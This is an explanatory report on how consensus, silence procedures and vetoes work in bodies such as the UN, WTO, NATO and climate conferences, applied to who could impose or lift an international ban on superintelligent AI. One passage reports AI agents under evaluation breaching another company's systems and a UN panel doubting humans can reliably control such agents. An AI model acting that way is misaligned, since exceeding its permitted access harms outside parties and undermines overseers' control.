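# Consensus by absence of objection or by express agreement: who can block the imposing or lifting of an AI ban

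## The two questions a decision rule for a ban must answer

Governments that want to ban a technology together need a rule for deciding when the ban starts and when it ends. Many international bodies decide by consensus, which can mean either that a proposal passes if nobody objects or that it passes only if everybody says yes. The difference now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because campaigners want states to prohibit the most powerful systems. Any such ban would give somebody the power to block its start and somebody, perhaps a different party, the power to block its end.

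On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched a one-sentence petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted before there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signature count has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

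That sentence does not specify who decides. The United Nations could impose the prohibition, or the parties to a new treaty could, or nearly two hundred parliaments could act separately. The sentence also does not specify how to count consent. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in FLI's poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If a later poll found 64% in favour of going ahead, it would be unclear whether that was strong buy-in, and whether an American figure could settle the matter for Brazil.

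The text also lacks a procedure for lifting the ban. The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary for lifting but not sufficient, so a body could find both satisfied and still keep the ban. Lifting it therefore requires a further decision, and the text does not specify who decides or how.

The signatories who have discussed this gap mostly defend it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, treats the sentence as a way to make a shared opinion visible, with policy to follow. He quotes another signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, who takes the same view, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, who points out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The policy analyst Dean Ball was unpersuaded. He said he would have kept quiet about a flat "never", but "until proven safe" worried him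 because he could not see how research would proceed under it. Tegmark's defence works for a petition, but it does not help the person who has to write the treaty.

Later texts have not filled the gap. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI and dozens of other organisations endorsed, repeats both conditions and again leaves out the body and the procedure. In the version on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a page of the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, scientists must agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, where the 2025 Statement has "will be done". An engineer might well accept that a safe design exists but doubt that the companies in the race would use it, and so would vote to lift the ban under the Declaration's wording but to keep it under the Statement's.

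### The vocabulary of voting

A majority is more than half of the votes, and a supermajority is a required share above one half, such as two thirds. The outcome under either rule can depend on whether abstaining members are included in the total. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, each member has one vote, ordinary questions need a majority, and important ones, such as recommendations on international peace and security, need two thirds of the members "present and voting". Members that abstain take part but vote neither yes nor no, and they do not count as voting. So if 100 of the 193 members vote yes, 50 vote no and 43 abstain, the proposal passes with exactly two thirds of the 150 votes, although just over half of all members expressly supported it. If the rule required two thirds of all members, the proposal would need 129 yes votes.

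In the European Union's Council of ministers, by contrast, a simple majority requires at least 14 of the 27 member states to vote in favour (Council of the European Union, *How does the Council vote?*). An abstention does not lower that number, so it has the same effect as a no.

The Council decides sensitive matters such as foreign policy unanimously, which gives each state a veto. Abstentions do not prevent a decision, however, so a unanimous act may have far fewer than 27 votes in favour. The treaty article, as reproduced on EUR-Lex, applies this rule to members "present in person or represented", so its wording does not cover an absent member without a representative.

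A veto is the power of one member to block a decision alone. The best-known example is in the UN Security Council, which has 15 members, five of them permanent. The Council's *Vote and Majority Required* states that a decision on a matter of substance passes only if at least nine members vote yes and no permanent member votes no. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, which neither counts towards the nine votes nor triggers the veto.

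In UN usage, consensus means adoption without a vote. According to the UN's guide *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, there is no consensus if 192 states agree on a text but one asks for a vote. States can let a text through despite having reservations, so consensus doesn't mean that every state fully supports it. About 80% of General Assembly resolutions are adopted by consensus. The World Trade Organization also defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection.

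### Silence and the default

Under these terms, a drafter must still decide whether silence counts as yes or no and, separately, which outcome stands if the body takes no decision.

There are two basic rules for treating silence. Under *objection-based consensus*, a decision passes if no member entitled to object does so formally; silence and absence count as agreement. Under an *affirmation-based rule*, a decision passes only if the required members expressly say yes, and silence counts as no. The *default outcome*, which is separate from both rules, is the state of affairs that stands if the body decides nothing.

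Suppose five people share a house. Their lease has a clause on pets, which they can change if they all agree. One of them proposes a change in the group chat, with a deadline of Friday. By Friday, three have written yes. One is travelling, one has not looked at the chat, and nobody has objected.

| | Silence counts as yes | Silence counts as no |
|---|---|---|
| The lease allows pets; the motion is to ban them | The ban begins | Pets stay |
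| The lease bans pets; the motion is to allow them | The ban ends | The ban stays |

The answers to the two questions are independent. Each row and each column has one house with pets and one without, so predicting whether there will be a cat requires knowing both how the housemates treat silence and what the lease contains.

Suppose instead that the traveller writes back on Thursday to say no. The motion then fails under both ways of counting, so the lease decides whether pets are allowed. If the lease allows pets, one cat owner can block a ban for as long as the five live there, and if it forbids them, one person with an allergy can block the lifting of the ban for just as long. Each has the same veto, which protects whatever the lease sets as the default. That default can differ from the present situation. If the lease contained a sunset clause, under which the pet ban ended on a set date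 unless the five renewed it, the person with the allergy would have to persuade everyone else to renew it, and the cat owner would not have to persuade anyone.

How a rule treats silence matters only for members who stay silent, but among states that is a large group. The UN's *Action Phase*, a guide to how the Assembly takes decisions, lists some of the reasons. A government may hold no strong view, or it may want to avoid pressure or recriminations over its vote. It may also have considerable objections and be willing to go along with the great majority, but find it difficult to vote in favour. A rule that requires an express yes will not get one from at least some of these governments, although none of them wanted to block the decision.

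Other members do not know what they think. In *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* (2015), the economist Laurent Bouton and two co-authors explain that rules giving everyone a veto are equivalent when each member is sure which option it prefers, but differ when members are unsure which decision is best. Under consensus, an unsure member can only block the proposal or let it through, with no way to register doubt. Their remedy keeps the veto but adds a quorum, so the proposal also fails if too many members abstain. They report that laboratory experiments strongly supported this rule over unanimity without a quorum. Few governments can be certain about the safety of a machine that nobody has built, so this argument ought to carry more weight for an AI ban than for, say, a budget.

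### Consensus of states, consensus of scientists

The consensus in the 2025 Statement is a state of opinion among scientists, not a voting rule. When states decide by consensus, a defined list of members decides on a text at a particular moment. The UN's treaty portal InforMEA describes the procedure: the chair asks whether there is consensus, hears no formal objection and declares the matter decided. Scientific consensus has no membership list and no date on which it takes effect, so someone has to read the papers and surveys and certify that it exists.

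Silence and dissent also count differently in diplomatic and scientific consensus. A state that says nothing in the room has let the text pass, whereas a computer scientist who has never written about controlling superintelligence has endorsed nothing. A scientific consensus can also survive a dissenting professor, while a single state can break a consensus of 193. The formal definition closest to scientific consensus comes from the standards bodies. Electropedia's entry for *consensus* (2013) defines it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and a note adds that this need not mean unanimity. Under this definition, whoever judges which opponents are "important" decides whether there is a consensus.

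The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 with 40 experts from all regions, is a plausible candidate to judge whether superintelligence will be safe. When the panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel examined an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The panel concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping this incident was no assurance that humans can reliably control such agents. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they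 seem unlikely to certify today that superintelligence will be safe.

Giving the panel that power would change it, though, because a panel whose signature could end a worldwide ban would come under pressure from every side. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes such bodies as a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments attuned to political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence. Bengio signed the 2025 Statement, which opponents of a ban would certainly raise. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) already criticizes the panel's definition of AI, which it describes as the consensus of 40 experts, for leaving out the people who build the systems.

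A certifying panel would also need its own decision rule. If its 40 members had to certify by consensus, with no member objecting, a single expert could block the certificate even though the condition is about broad scientific opinion.

### What a drafter has to fix

The first question is which body decides, because that determines who has a vote. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so a vote there could call for a ban without binding anyone. Security Council resolutions can bind, but any of the five permanent members can veto them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) contains a draft treaty, written with the Statement in mind, that puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. FLI's leaders have lately talked more about national regulators.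 In September 2026 its chief executive asked every country to license AI companies and to halt the most dangerous capabilities (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). That same week 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

The rule must also settle the motion, the exact proposition that members accept or refuse. "Shall the ban end?" and "shall the ban continue?" put the burden on opposite sides, even if no member's view changes. The motion also needs a definition of what is banned. FLI's preamble defines superintelligence as outperforming humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release uses "most", and a system could meet the looser test years before the stricter one. In *Superintelligence*, a debate on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ball argued that any statutory definition would catch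 useful systems, such as one that had largely solved mathematics. Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. He said it could list the harms society will not accept and require companies to satisfy independent experts, much as drug makers do. That would replace one motion about a whole class of AI with a separate motion for each system.

Third, the clause has to state how consent is counted: who may vote or object, what form an objection must take, when it is due, and what effect an abstention, an absence or a failure to reply has. The European and UN examples show why writing only "by consensus" or "unanimously" is not enough.

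Fourth, the drafter has to state the default outcome, because there will be one even if the text omits it. The General Assembly's rule on ties, for example, states what happens in a deadlock, so members don't have to argue about it afterwards. If a vote splits equally, they vote again within 48 hours, and if they split again, the proposal counts as rejected.

The last option is a fallback vote, which lets a body decide by a supermajority once consensus has failed. The talks on a global plastics treaty had a draft rule for one, rule 38.1, quoted in Down To Earth's *INC-2 decides Open-Ended Working Group; may delay negotiations*. Under it, negotiators were to make every effort to reach consensus and, as a last resort, decide by two thirds of those present and voting. India, with support from Saudi Arabia and other countries, insisted on keeping the rule in brackets, which mark text that is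 still open in treaty drafting. Negotiators were never able to use the vote. Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* treats its absence as a weakness throughout the process and finds the same omission in the UN's climate negotiations.

A fallback vote matters even if nobody ever calls one. The UN guide explains that while a vote remains possible, a delegation that holds out too long risks losing the vote, along with the concessions it has already won. Without that possibility, every delegation has the equivalent of a veto. States that expect to be outvoted therefore have good reason to keep the voting rule in brackets, as text not yet agreed, and a drafter who leaves the fallback for later will have to negotiate it with them during the first real dispute.

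## Defining consensus as the absence of a formal objection

The plastics negotiators fought over a fallback vote because consensus lets a single delegation stop a text. How a delegation can do so depends on how the body defines consensus. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members set the rules of international trade, has one of the few treaty definitions of consensus. Article IX:1 of its founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994, continues an older "practice of decision-making by consensus". Under footnote 1, a body has decided by consensus if no member at the meeting "formally objects" to the proposal.

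Naidu (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, breaks the footnote into three conditions that must all hold: a WTO body meets, members attend, and no member present formally objects. Writing for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Naidu reads each condition strictly because small delegations depend on them.

An absent member cannot block a decision. In November 1995 the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, made this explicit for waivers and new memberships. It said that a member with a problem should make sure to attend, because the others will assume that an absent member has no objection. The Council's quorum is a simple majority of the members, which is now 84. In principle, one government could propose a text, 83 could say nothing, 82 could stay away, and the result would be a consensus decision of the whole WTO. Some of the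 smallest members have no permanent mission in Geneva, so they are often absent for lack of money. The footnote at least guarantees a meeting, where a delegate can take the floor or raise a point of order. A silence procedure removes that chance by replacing the meeting with a written deadline.

A member that attends and stays silent counts as agreeing. A reluctant member can criticize the text and ask the secretariat to minute its reservation without blocking the decision. Only a formal objection blocks it, and the footnote does not specify what makes an objection formal.

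### The law of the sea and the UN

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses nearly the same words and adds a timetable for handling objections. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to regulate mining of the deep ocean floor, and the Authority's 36-member Council needs consensus for some of its most important decisions, including the mining rules. Article 161(8)(e) defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". The Council's president has 14 days after a proposal reaches the Council to determine whether any member would formally object. If so, the president has three days to convene a conciliation committee of at most nine Council members, which then has 14 days to seek a version that no member would formally object to. If it finds none, it must report the grounds for the opposition.

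The objector keeps its veto throughout, but others learn of the objection weeks before the decision and its grounds are recorded in writing, which is more than the WTO's footnote requires.

The General Assembly's rules do not define consensus. The UN's lawyers have described it as a practice in which delegations that disagree with the general trend record their reservations and do not force a vote. After the Assembly adopts a resolution, a state may explain its position or "dissociate" itself from a paragraph it dislikes, but the resolution stands.

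An objection has very different effects in the General Assembly and the WTO. In the General Assembly, a state that breaks consensus gets a vote, which it will probably lose. The WTO's Marrakesh Agreement also provides for a vote when consensus fails, with one vote for each member. But members have voted very few times in thirty years, according to *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (2025) by Peter Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body. One of those votes was on the admission of Ecuador in the mid-1990s. Van den Bossche thinks members have good reasons to avoid voting. Consensus gives small members an equal voice, at least in theory, and a country is unlikely to comply with a majority decision that goes against its vital interests. An objection at the WTO therefore usually kills the proposal, but this veto depends on members' reluctance to vote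 as well as on the definition of consensus.

### How non-opposition differs from unanimity

In *The Rule of Non-Opposition* (2014), the French sociologist Philippe Urfalino named this way of deciding and argued that it is not a form of unanimous voting. In a unanimous vote, each member says whether it approves, and someone counts the answers. Under the rule of non-opposition, someone states what the group seems ready to decide, and if no one contests it, the group has decided without a count. Urfalino calls the result an apparent consensus because people can observe only that no one openly objected, not what each member privately thinks.

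A committee of ten might have three members who want a proposal, five who are indifferent and two who mildly dislike it. If all ten have to vote yes, the proposal fails. Under the rule of non-opposition, it passes if the two who dislike it decide it is not worth objecting to. A determined opponent would stop it under either rule, so the rules differ only in how they treat members whose dislike is weaker than their reluctance to object.

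Some members are more reluctant to object than others. Urfalino observed that the rule suits groups whose members have an equal right to take part but unequal influence. Experts on a committee may reasonably defer to the one who knows the subject best. Governments may defer for other reasons. Although all of them hold the same formal veto, a country that depends on the proposal's sponsors for aid may hesitate to use it, while a large economy can object and still expect other governments to work with it.

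### From the floor to the gavel

Before the closing meeting, the chair has usually spent days asking delegations whether they could accept the text. The formal step takes seconds. The chair names the document, proposes that the meeting adopt it and looks for raised nameplates. If there are none, the chair announces that it is so decided and brings down the gavel. A delegation that wants to block the text must get the floor before the gavel falls and make clear that it opposes adoption, while one that only wants to register its unhappiness can wait until afterwards.

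Defining consensus as the absence of a formal objection makes the chair the judge of whether anyone has objected. The chair often has to make this judgment before dawn on the last night of a conference that the chair's own government is hosting.

At the closing session of the UN climate conference in Cancún in December 2010, Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, said there was no consensus because his country opposed the proposed agreements. He considered their emission pledges far too weak. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, who was chairing the session, answered that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one country a veto over more than 190 others. She had Bolivia's position noted and declared the agreements adopted, to applause. Solón called this a breach of the rules and a dangerous precedent, and said Bolivia would take the matter to the International Court of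 Justice.

Nobody doubted that Bolivia had objected. Espinosa could overrule the objection because the parties to the climate convention have never adopted their draft rule on voting or agreed on a definition of consensus. If the WTO's footnote had applied, Solón's argument would have been much stronger than hers.

Overruling a member can also disrupt later negotiations. At the climate conference in Doha in 2012, the presiding minister gavelled through a package while Russia was trying to object. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to accept the agenda of one of the convention's standing bodies unless it included a discussion of how the parties make decisions. That body got no work done that session.

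At the UN biodiversity conference in Montreal on 19 December 2022, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) failed to block a global framework because its statement was not treated as a formal objection. The framework includes a target of conserving 30% of land and sea by 2030. The DRC wanted a new biodiversity fund, separate from the existing one, and its delegate said that the country could not support the text as it stood. Minutes later Huang Runqiu, the Chinese environment minister, who was presiding, declared the framework adopted. The DRC protested that it had formally objected, and a UN lawyer replied that it had not. Cameroon's delegate called the adoption a fraud and Uganda's spoke of a coup d'état, but the framework still stands. The lawyer's distinction was defensible, because governments at the UN routinely let through texts they cannot support, even though in ordinary speech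 those words would mean they were against them. Still, a delegation ought to know before it speaks which words will count as a formal objection.

At the WTO General Council in December 2025, the chair invited members to "endorse the overall assessment on the way forward" to the next ministerial conference, and the Council "so agreed". According to the minutes that Naidu quotes, the United States immediately said that the item was not one for decision and that "we did not agree to anything". The chair replied that members had endorsed only the overall focus of the work, not every detail in the reports. The chair did not treat the American statement as a formal objection, and preparations continued unchanged.

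The United States had spoken after the decision, which is too late under the footnote. But it complained that it had never known a decision was coming. The footnote covers only a "proposed decision" on a matter submitted to the body, and a member can hardly object in time if it doesn't recognise that a decision is being proposed.

Other members may be able to settle a disputed ruling by the chair. Under the UN General Assembly's rules of procedure, a member can appeal against the president's ruling, which stands unless a majority of those present and voting overturn it. Under such a rule, a lone objector whom the chair ignores needs a majority to get its veto back. To secure the veto, a drafter therefore has to specify what wording counts as an objection, require the chair to ask for objections to a named text before declaring it adopted, and exclude rulings on whether someone objected from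 majority appeal. A drafter who wants chairs to have some room to do what Espinosa did can leave these points vague, as the parties to the climate convention have.

### Objecting because the text is too weak

A government that objects may want to do more rather than less, as Bolivia did in 2010 and several parties did at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026.

The Turkish presidency of COP31 released the third draft of an overarching political text, the Antalya Pact, on 22 November, nearly two days after the conference should have ended. Murat Kurum, the environment minister who presided, told delegates that nobody had got everything they wanted and that this was also what consensus meant. When parties objected from the floor, Kurum said, "It seems that there are parties that object to this text," according to Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact*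 (2026), and he declared the decisions not adopted.

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries had rejected the pact, which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) describes a closing session in which everyone already knew the pact would fail and delegations competed to explain why. The EU, Panama and some island states blamed the lack of a clear reference to fossil fuels. The African Group and much of the developing world blamed rich countries for not paying what they had promised.

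Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, and much of their account of the closed meetings comes from unnamed sources. They report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a "transition away from fossil fuels", and that many developing countries said in the closing session that they would have adopted the pact despite its faults.

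The same article also shows that other parties besides the EU had a veto that weekend. The night before, negotiators from several developing-country groups had told the presidency that they could not join a consensus on a text that included voluntary initiatives such as the fossil fuel roadmap, and the presidency left the roadmap out. Because those governments had used their veto on the draft in a private meeting, they had no need to object in public, and a count of public objections would miss their veto. The EU and its allies then had to choose between accepting the result and raising their nameplates in front of the cameras.

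The objectors got the default outcome, no pact, instead of the stronger text. Presumably some of them preferred that to a weak pact that governments could cite for years as the agreed position. A government that wanted a strict AI ban and was offered a loose one would face the same choice. Other unfinished items moved to the agenda of the next conference, including, according to Chatterjee and Kung, one on how the convention's parties take decisions.

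Kurum did not try to declare the pact adopted over objections. He faced several objectors, including the EU, whereas Espinosa had faced only one. It is hard to imagine any chair merely noting the EU's objection and proceeding, which is roughly what one would expect from Urfalino's point about unequal influence.

### The WTO's fight over disciplining objections

The current dispute at the WTO is over whether a member needs a good reason to object. It grew out of an agreement to simplify investment procedures, which 126 members finished in February 2024. The agreement is plurilateral, meaning it would bind only the members that joined it. Its sponsors wanted to add it to Annex 4 of the Marrakesh Agreement, the part of the WTO rulebook reserved for plurilateral agreements. Under Article X:9, ministers can do that "exclusively by consensus". India blocked this, and South Africa and Türkiye later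 did too. Van den Bossche explains that India objects to negotiations that not all members have approved, and wants the WTO to deal first with older promises to developing countries. The agreement now has the support of 131 members, 94 of them developing economies, according to figures quoted in Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026).

Nine members, including Singapore, Switzerland and The Gambia, responded in 2024 by proposing "responsible consensus". Members would promise to support the interests of the whole system while pursuing their own, to be flexible, and to negotiate on facts and evidence. Türkiye pointed out that it was unclear how any of this would work in practice. China then suggested that a member blocking a decision should give clear and convincing reasons and keep negotiating, and that an appointed mediator should step in when an overwhelming majority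 is in favour. The proposals of 2026 are meant to give these ideas practical effect.

Argentina would go furthest in requiring reasons. Its paper of May 2026, as quoted by Ravi Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, covers plurilateral agreements with broad support, which could mean two thirds of the members or 66% of trade in the sector. A member could oppose adding such an agreement only by submitting its reasons in writing and stating that the matter concerned a vital national interest. It would "bear the burden of proof to justify its veto". The criteria do not specify who would judge that proof, so it is unclear what would happen if the objector considered its proof sufficient and the other members did not.

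In an informal paper quoted in Ravi Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, Switzerland suggests that members agree not to block a decision if it does not affect their economic interests and they would have no duty to implement it. The Swiss use the economic term "Pareto improvement" for a change that leaves some better off and nobody worse off. The European Union also wants to limit blocking. Its *EU Submission on WTO Reform* criticises the "misguided practice of equating consensus with unanimity" and proposes, among other tools, "raising the political cost of blocking decisions". The UK wants members to stop blocking the investment agreement and a similar one on electronic commerce.

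Other proposals would lower the standard for procedural matters. Australia would keep the formal-objection test for fundamental decisions, but for procedural and administrative ones it would use the standards bodies' looser test of no sustained opposition from an important interest. The EU wants to stop members from using consensus to block an agenda, as the United States once did when it refused to adopt a meeting's agenda because it included Venezuela's complaint against the United States. Van den Bossche would allow a vote when a member abuses consensus on procedural matters.

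All these governments say they want to keep consensus. They argue that members of the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, were expected to refrain from blocking decisions unless a vital national interest was at stake, and that members no longer show this restraint. The EU counts only two agreements among the full membership in thirty years. The argument is particularly strong for plurilateral deals, because members that stay out take on no obligations. As China put it, they can let the majority move ahead without being compelled to do so themselves. Members that cannot get a deal into the WTO may also take it elsewhere, where smaller members have even less influence over the rules.

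India, the African Group, the least developed countries and the wider African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) group defend the footnote as it is. They argue first that the text does not require objections to be "responsible" or "constructive". They also argue that consensus protects the smallest and poorest members, which have little else to bargain with in the organisation. Samoa, speaking for the ACP group in 2024, called the idea of responsible consensus innocuous enough but feared that some members would use it to open the way to a fundamental change.

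At a day-long meeting on 22 July 2026, these groups, along with Brazil, Pakistan and Türkiye, also rejected the reformers' explanation for the deadlock. They argued that it comes from unkept promises on matters such as farm subsidies, and that a new decision rule would not repair the lost trust. The United States insisted that members had fulfilled all the mandates. This account comes from Ravi Kanth's July report, *WTO* (2026), which relies on anonymous diplomats and is openly hostile to the reformers. Still, Australia's reported summary seems fair in saying that the two sides disagree over whether the problem is past promises or the process.

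Neither side is wholly consistent. The United States recommended "responsible tolerance" on procedural matters in 2024 but kept blocking the appointment of appeal judges, even though 130 members supported appointing them. On the other side, the ACP group has nothing positive to say about plurilateral deals, although two thirds of its members have joined the investment agreement, as Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out.

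The reformers have the stronger case on agendas, because a member that stops a meeting from taking place could protect the same interests by objecting at the meeting. Their case is weaker on affected interests, because whether India has an interest is itself in dispute. India takes on no duties under the investment agreement, but it argues that admitting such deals changes what kind of organisation the WTO is. A test limited to "economic interests" would exclude that argument without a hearing. The EU wants to make blocking more burdensome, but the burden would fall on large and small objectors alike, and the large ones could bear it more easily.

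The Swiss test would also work unevenly in an AI treaty. Every party could object to imposing a ban, because every party would have a duty to implement it. Lifting the ban would give nobody a new duty, so a country without an AI industry might be judged to have no economic interests at stake and lose its right to object, even if it feared for its citizens' lives.

By late 2026 the talks had produced papers but little progress. In September India circulated principles for safeguards under which it might accept plurilateral deals, and experts disagree about whether its position has really softened. The WTO (2026) reported that in October delegations were still discussing how to organise the talks. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) judges that members are keeping the discussion going until politics allows more. Members are aiming for some kind of outcome at the ministerial conference due in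 2028.

### Why a single member can stop a change to the rule

Changing the footnote would require acceptance by every WTO member. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) describes the amendment procedure. A member proposes an amendment to the Ministerial Conference, which tries for at least 90 days to reach consensus on sending it to the members. If that fails, a two-thirds majority, 111 of the 166, can send it anyway. For most provisions, once two thirds of the members have accepted the amendment, it takes effect for at least those members. But under Article X:2, a change to Article IX, which contains the consensus rule, takes effect only when every member has accepted it. The same applies to a change to Article X, so a majority cannot first relax the amendment rule and then use it to change the footnote.

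The footnote counts silence as agreement, but amending it requires every member to deposit an instrument of acceptance under Article X:2, so silence on an amendment counts as a no. This affirmation-based rule gives a veto even to governments that have no view. India could block an amendment by refusing to accept it, and a small country could block one because its parliament had not considered it, even if the other 165 members had accepted.

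The different reform ideas therefore face very different obstacles.

| Change sought | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Members agree among themselves to give reasons, or to hold back when a decision does not affect them | An understanding among members or new rules of procedure; the formal veto remains |
| A lower standard of consensus for procedural matters | An interpretation by three quarters of the members, which opponents would contest, or an amendment that all accept |
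| Adding plurilateral agreements to Annex 4 over an objection | An amendment that all accept |
| Voting when consensus fails | On Australia's reading, no change to the text |

Naidu concludes that a genuine change to the consensus standard has to go through the amendment provisions in Article X. Article IX:2 lets three quarters of the members, or 125, adopt a binding interpretation of the treaty, but it forbids them to use this power in a way that would undermine those provisions. The footnote that defines consensus has no exception for unaffected members, and reading one into it would look much like an amendment.

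Australia's argument about voting is the most interesting because it requires no change to the treaty. Article IX:1 provides that members vote when they cannot reach consensus, so on this view the veto is a habit with no legal force. Australia adds that the footnote does not rule out finding a consensus by other means. The wording gives this some support, since it says that a body has decided by consensus "if" nobody objects, not "only if". The ACP and African groups reply that three quarters of a century of practice has settled the matter. This is a serious reply because the treaty requires members to continue the GATT's practice, but the next sentence of the same article provides for the vote. Australia seems to be right on the text alone, but that will not help much while most members believe that a vote would do more damage than the deadlock.

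After the General Council failed twice in 2025 to reach consensus on adding the electronic commerce agreement to Annex 4, the agreement's 66 participants announced in March 2026 that they would go ahead under interim arrangements. Critics dispute whether WTO staff may service a deal that the WTO has not adopted. The participants can still trade with one another on the new terms, whatever India does. Going ahead without a holdout would work less well for an AI ban, because the holdout could keep building the systems that the other states had given up.

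## Deciding whether silence counts as a yes

The objectors at the WTO and in Antalya were in the room when the chair put the question. Many bodies also decide in writing, between meetings or when nobody can travel. Under a *silence procedure*, the chair sends every member a proposal with a deadline, and the body adopts it unless a member objects by then. Some treaties have a similar rule for their own amendments, so a government can take on new legal duties by not responding.

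### Draft, deadline, objection

The UN General Assembly adopted a written silence procedure early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when its members could not meet. On 24 March 2020 its president proposed taking decisions by letter and gave members until noon on 27 March to object. No member objected, which counted as adopting the procedure, and the president of the UN General Assembly (2020) then wrote that it was in effect from 12:01 p.m. The UN General Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly during the coronavirus disease* (2020) let the president use it only while he considered a full meeting impracticable. It was due to lapse at the end of May unless members extended it in the same way. They must have done so, because they were still adopting texts by silence in August.

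The UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) describes the Assembly's silence procedure. The president consulted the General Committee, which steers the Assembly's work, and then sent all members the draft, any information about its cost and an exact deadline for objections, at least 72 hours away. A member could break silence by emailing the president a letter or a diplomatic note before the deadline. If no one objected, a second letter confirmed the adoption. Members with doubts could still explain their position in writing, and the president circulated explanations that arrived within an hour of the deadline.

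If a member objected, the president informed everyone and could send the draft and the objections back to the sponsors or to a facilitator. A revised draft then went through another round with the same minimum notice. This was the only way to proceed after an objection, because the Assembly had no technical means of holding a vote.

Because there was no vote to fall back on, one emailed objection was enough to stop a text, so each of the 193 members had a veto that the Assembly's ordinary rules have never given them. The first texts the Assembly adopted this way, on 2 April, were a resolution on global solidarity against the virus and two decisions on the International Law Commission and the Disarmament Commission (UN General Assembly, 2020). When members met in September, they simply took note of what they had adopted (UN General Assembly, *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions*,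 2020).

NATO routinely treats silence as agreement. NATO (2023) describes a decision as an agreement "reached by common consent" and says that members never vote, but they don't have to agree expressly. According to the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024), ambassadors often cannot give their government's final position at the table, so the chair circulates the text with a deadline for objections. An ally breaks silence by notifying the staff of its objection in writing, and the text normally goes back to the committee. By tradition, NATO does not publicly name the ally, although governments leak the name when they find that useful.

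Greece's position in 1999 shows why a government might want to stay silent. NATO was deciding whether to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and polls found that about 95% of the Greek public opposed it. The Greek government let the deadline for objecting pass. Leo Michel, in *NATO Decisionmaking*, thinks that if ambassadors had been required to raise their hands, domestic pressure would probably have forced Greece to vote against, and one or two other reluctant allies might have followed. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible, so the bombing may have depended on NATO counting Greece's silence as agreement.

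Greece could easily stay silent because joining the consensus did not oblige it to fight, and it stayed out of the combat missions. A state that let an AI ban pass in silence would have to obey the ban like everyone else. Its government would therefore have more reason to object, so the Greek case probably overstates how reluctant a state could be and still stay silent.

When a member breaks silence, the others may bypass its objection instead of improving the text. In February 2003, with an American-led invasion of Iraq approaching, Türkiye asked NATO to plan for its defence. France, Germany and Belgium objected. After several days, Germany and Belgium accepted a compromise to move the request to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat and so could not object. The committee soon agreed to the request.

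### The WTO fisheries text

On Friday 20 February 2026, five weeks before ministers were to meet in Yaoundé, the chair of the WTO's Negotiating Group on Rules circulated a draft decision on fisheries subsidies. He wrote that he would recommend sending the text to ministers through the General Council unless members "indicate otherwise" by the close of business on Monday 2 March.

Naidu objects that nobody had authorised him to proceed without a meeting. WTO bodies had treated silence as agreement before, but for smaller matters or with permission. The budget committee agreed at a meeting in November 2024 to use this method for changes to the staff pension plan, and endorsed the changes four days later. The trade facilitation committee used it for some administrative decisions in 2021 and 2023. Fisheries subsidies are a matter of substance, and the treaty defines consensus by what members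 do at a meeting, so a written deadline does not fit easily with it.

Naidu's other objection is about staff. Before the conference, small delegations were already trying to keep up with parallel informal talks, closed group sessions and short timetables. The chair's deadline gave them six working days to read the text, consult their capital and reply. A large mission can assign somebody to that, but a delegation of two may miss the deadline, and its silence then looks like agreement.

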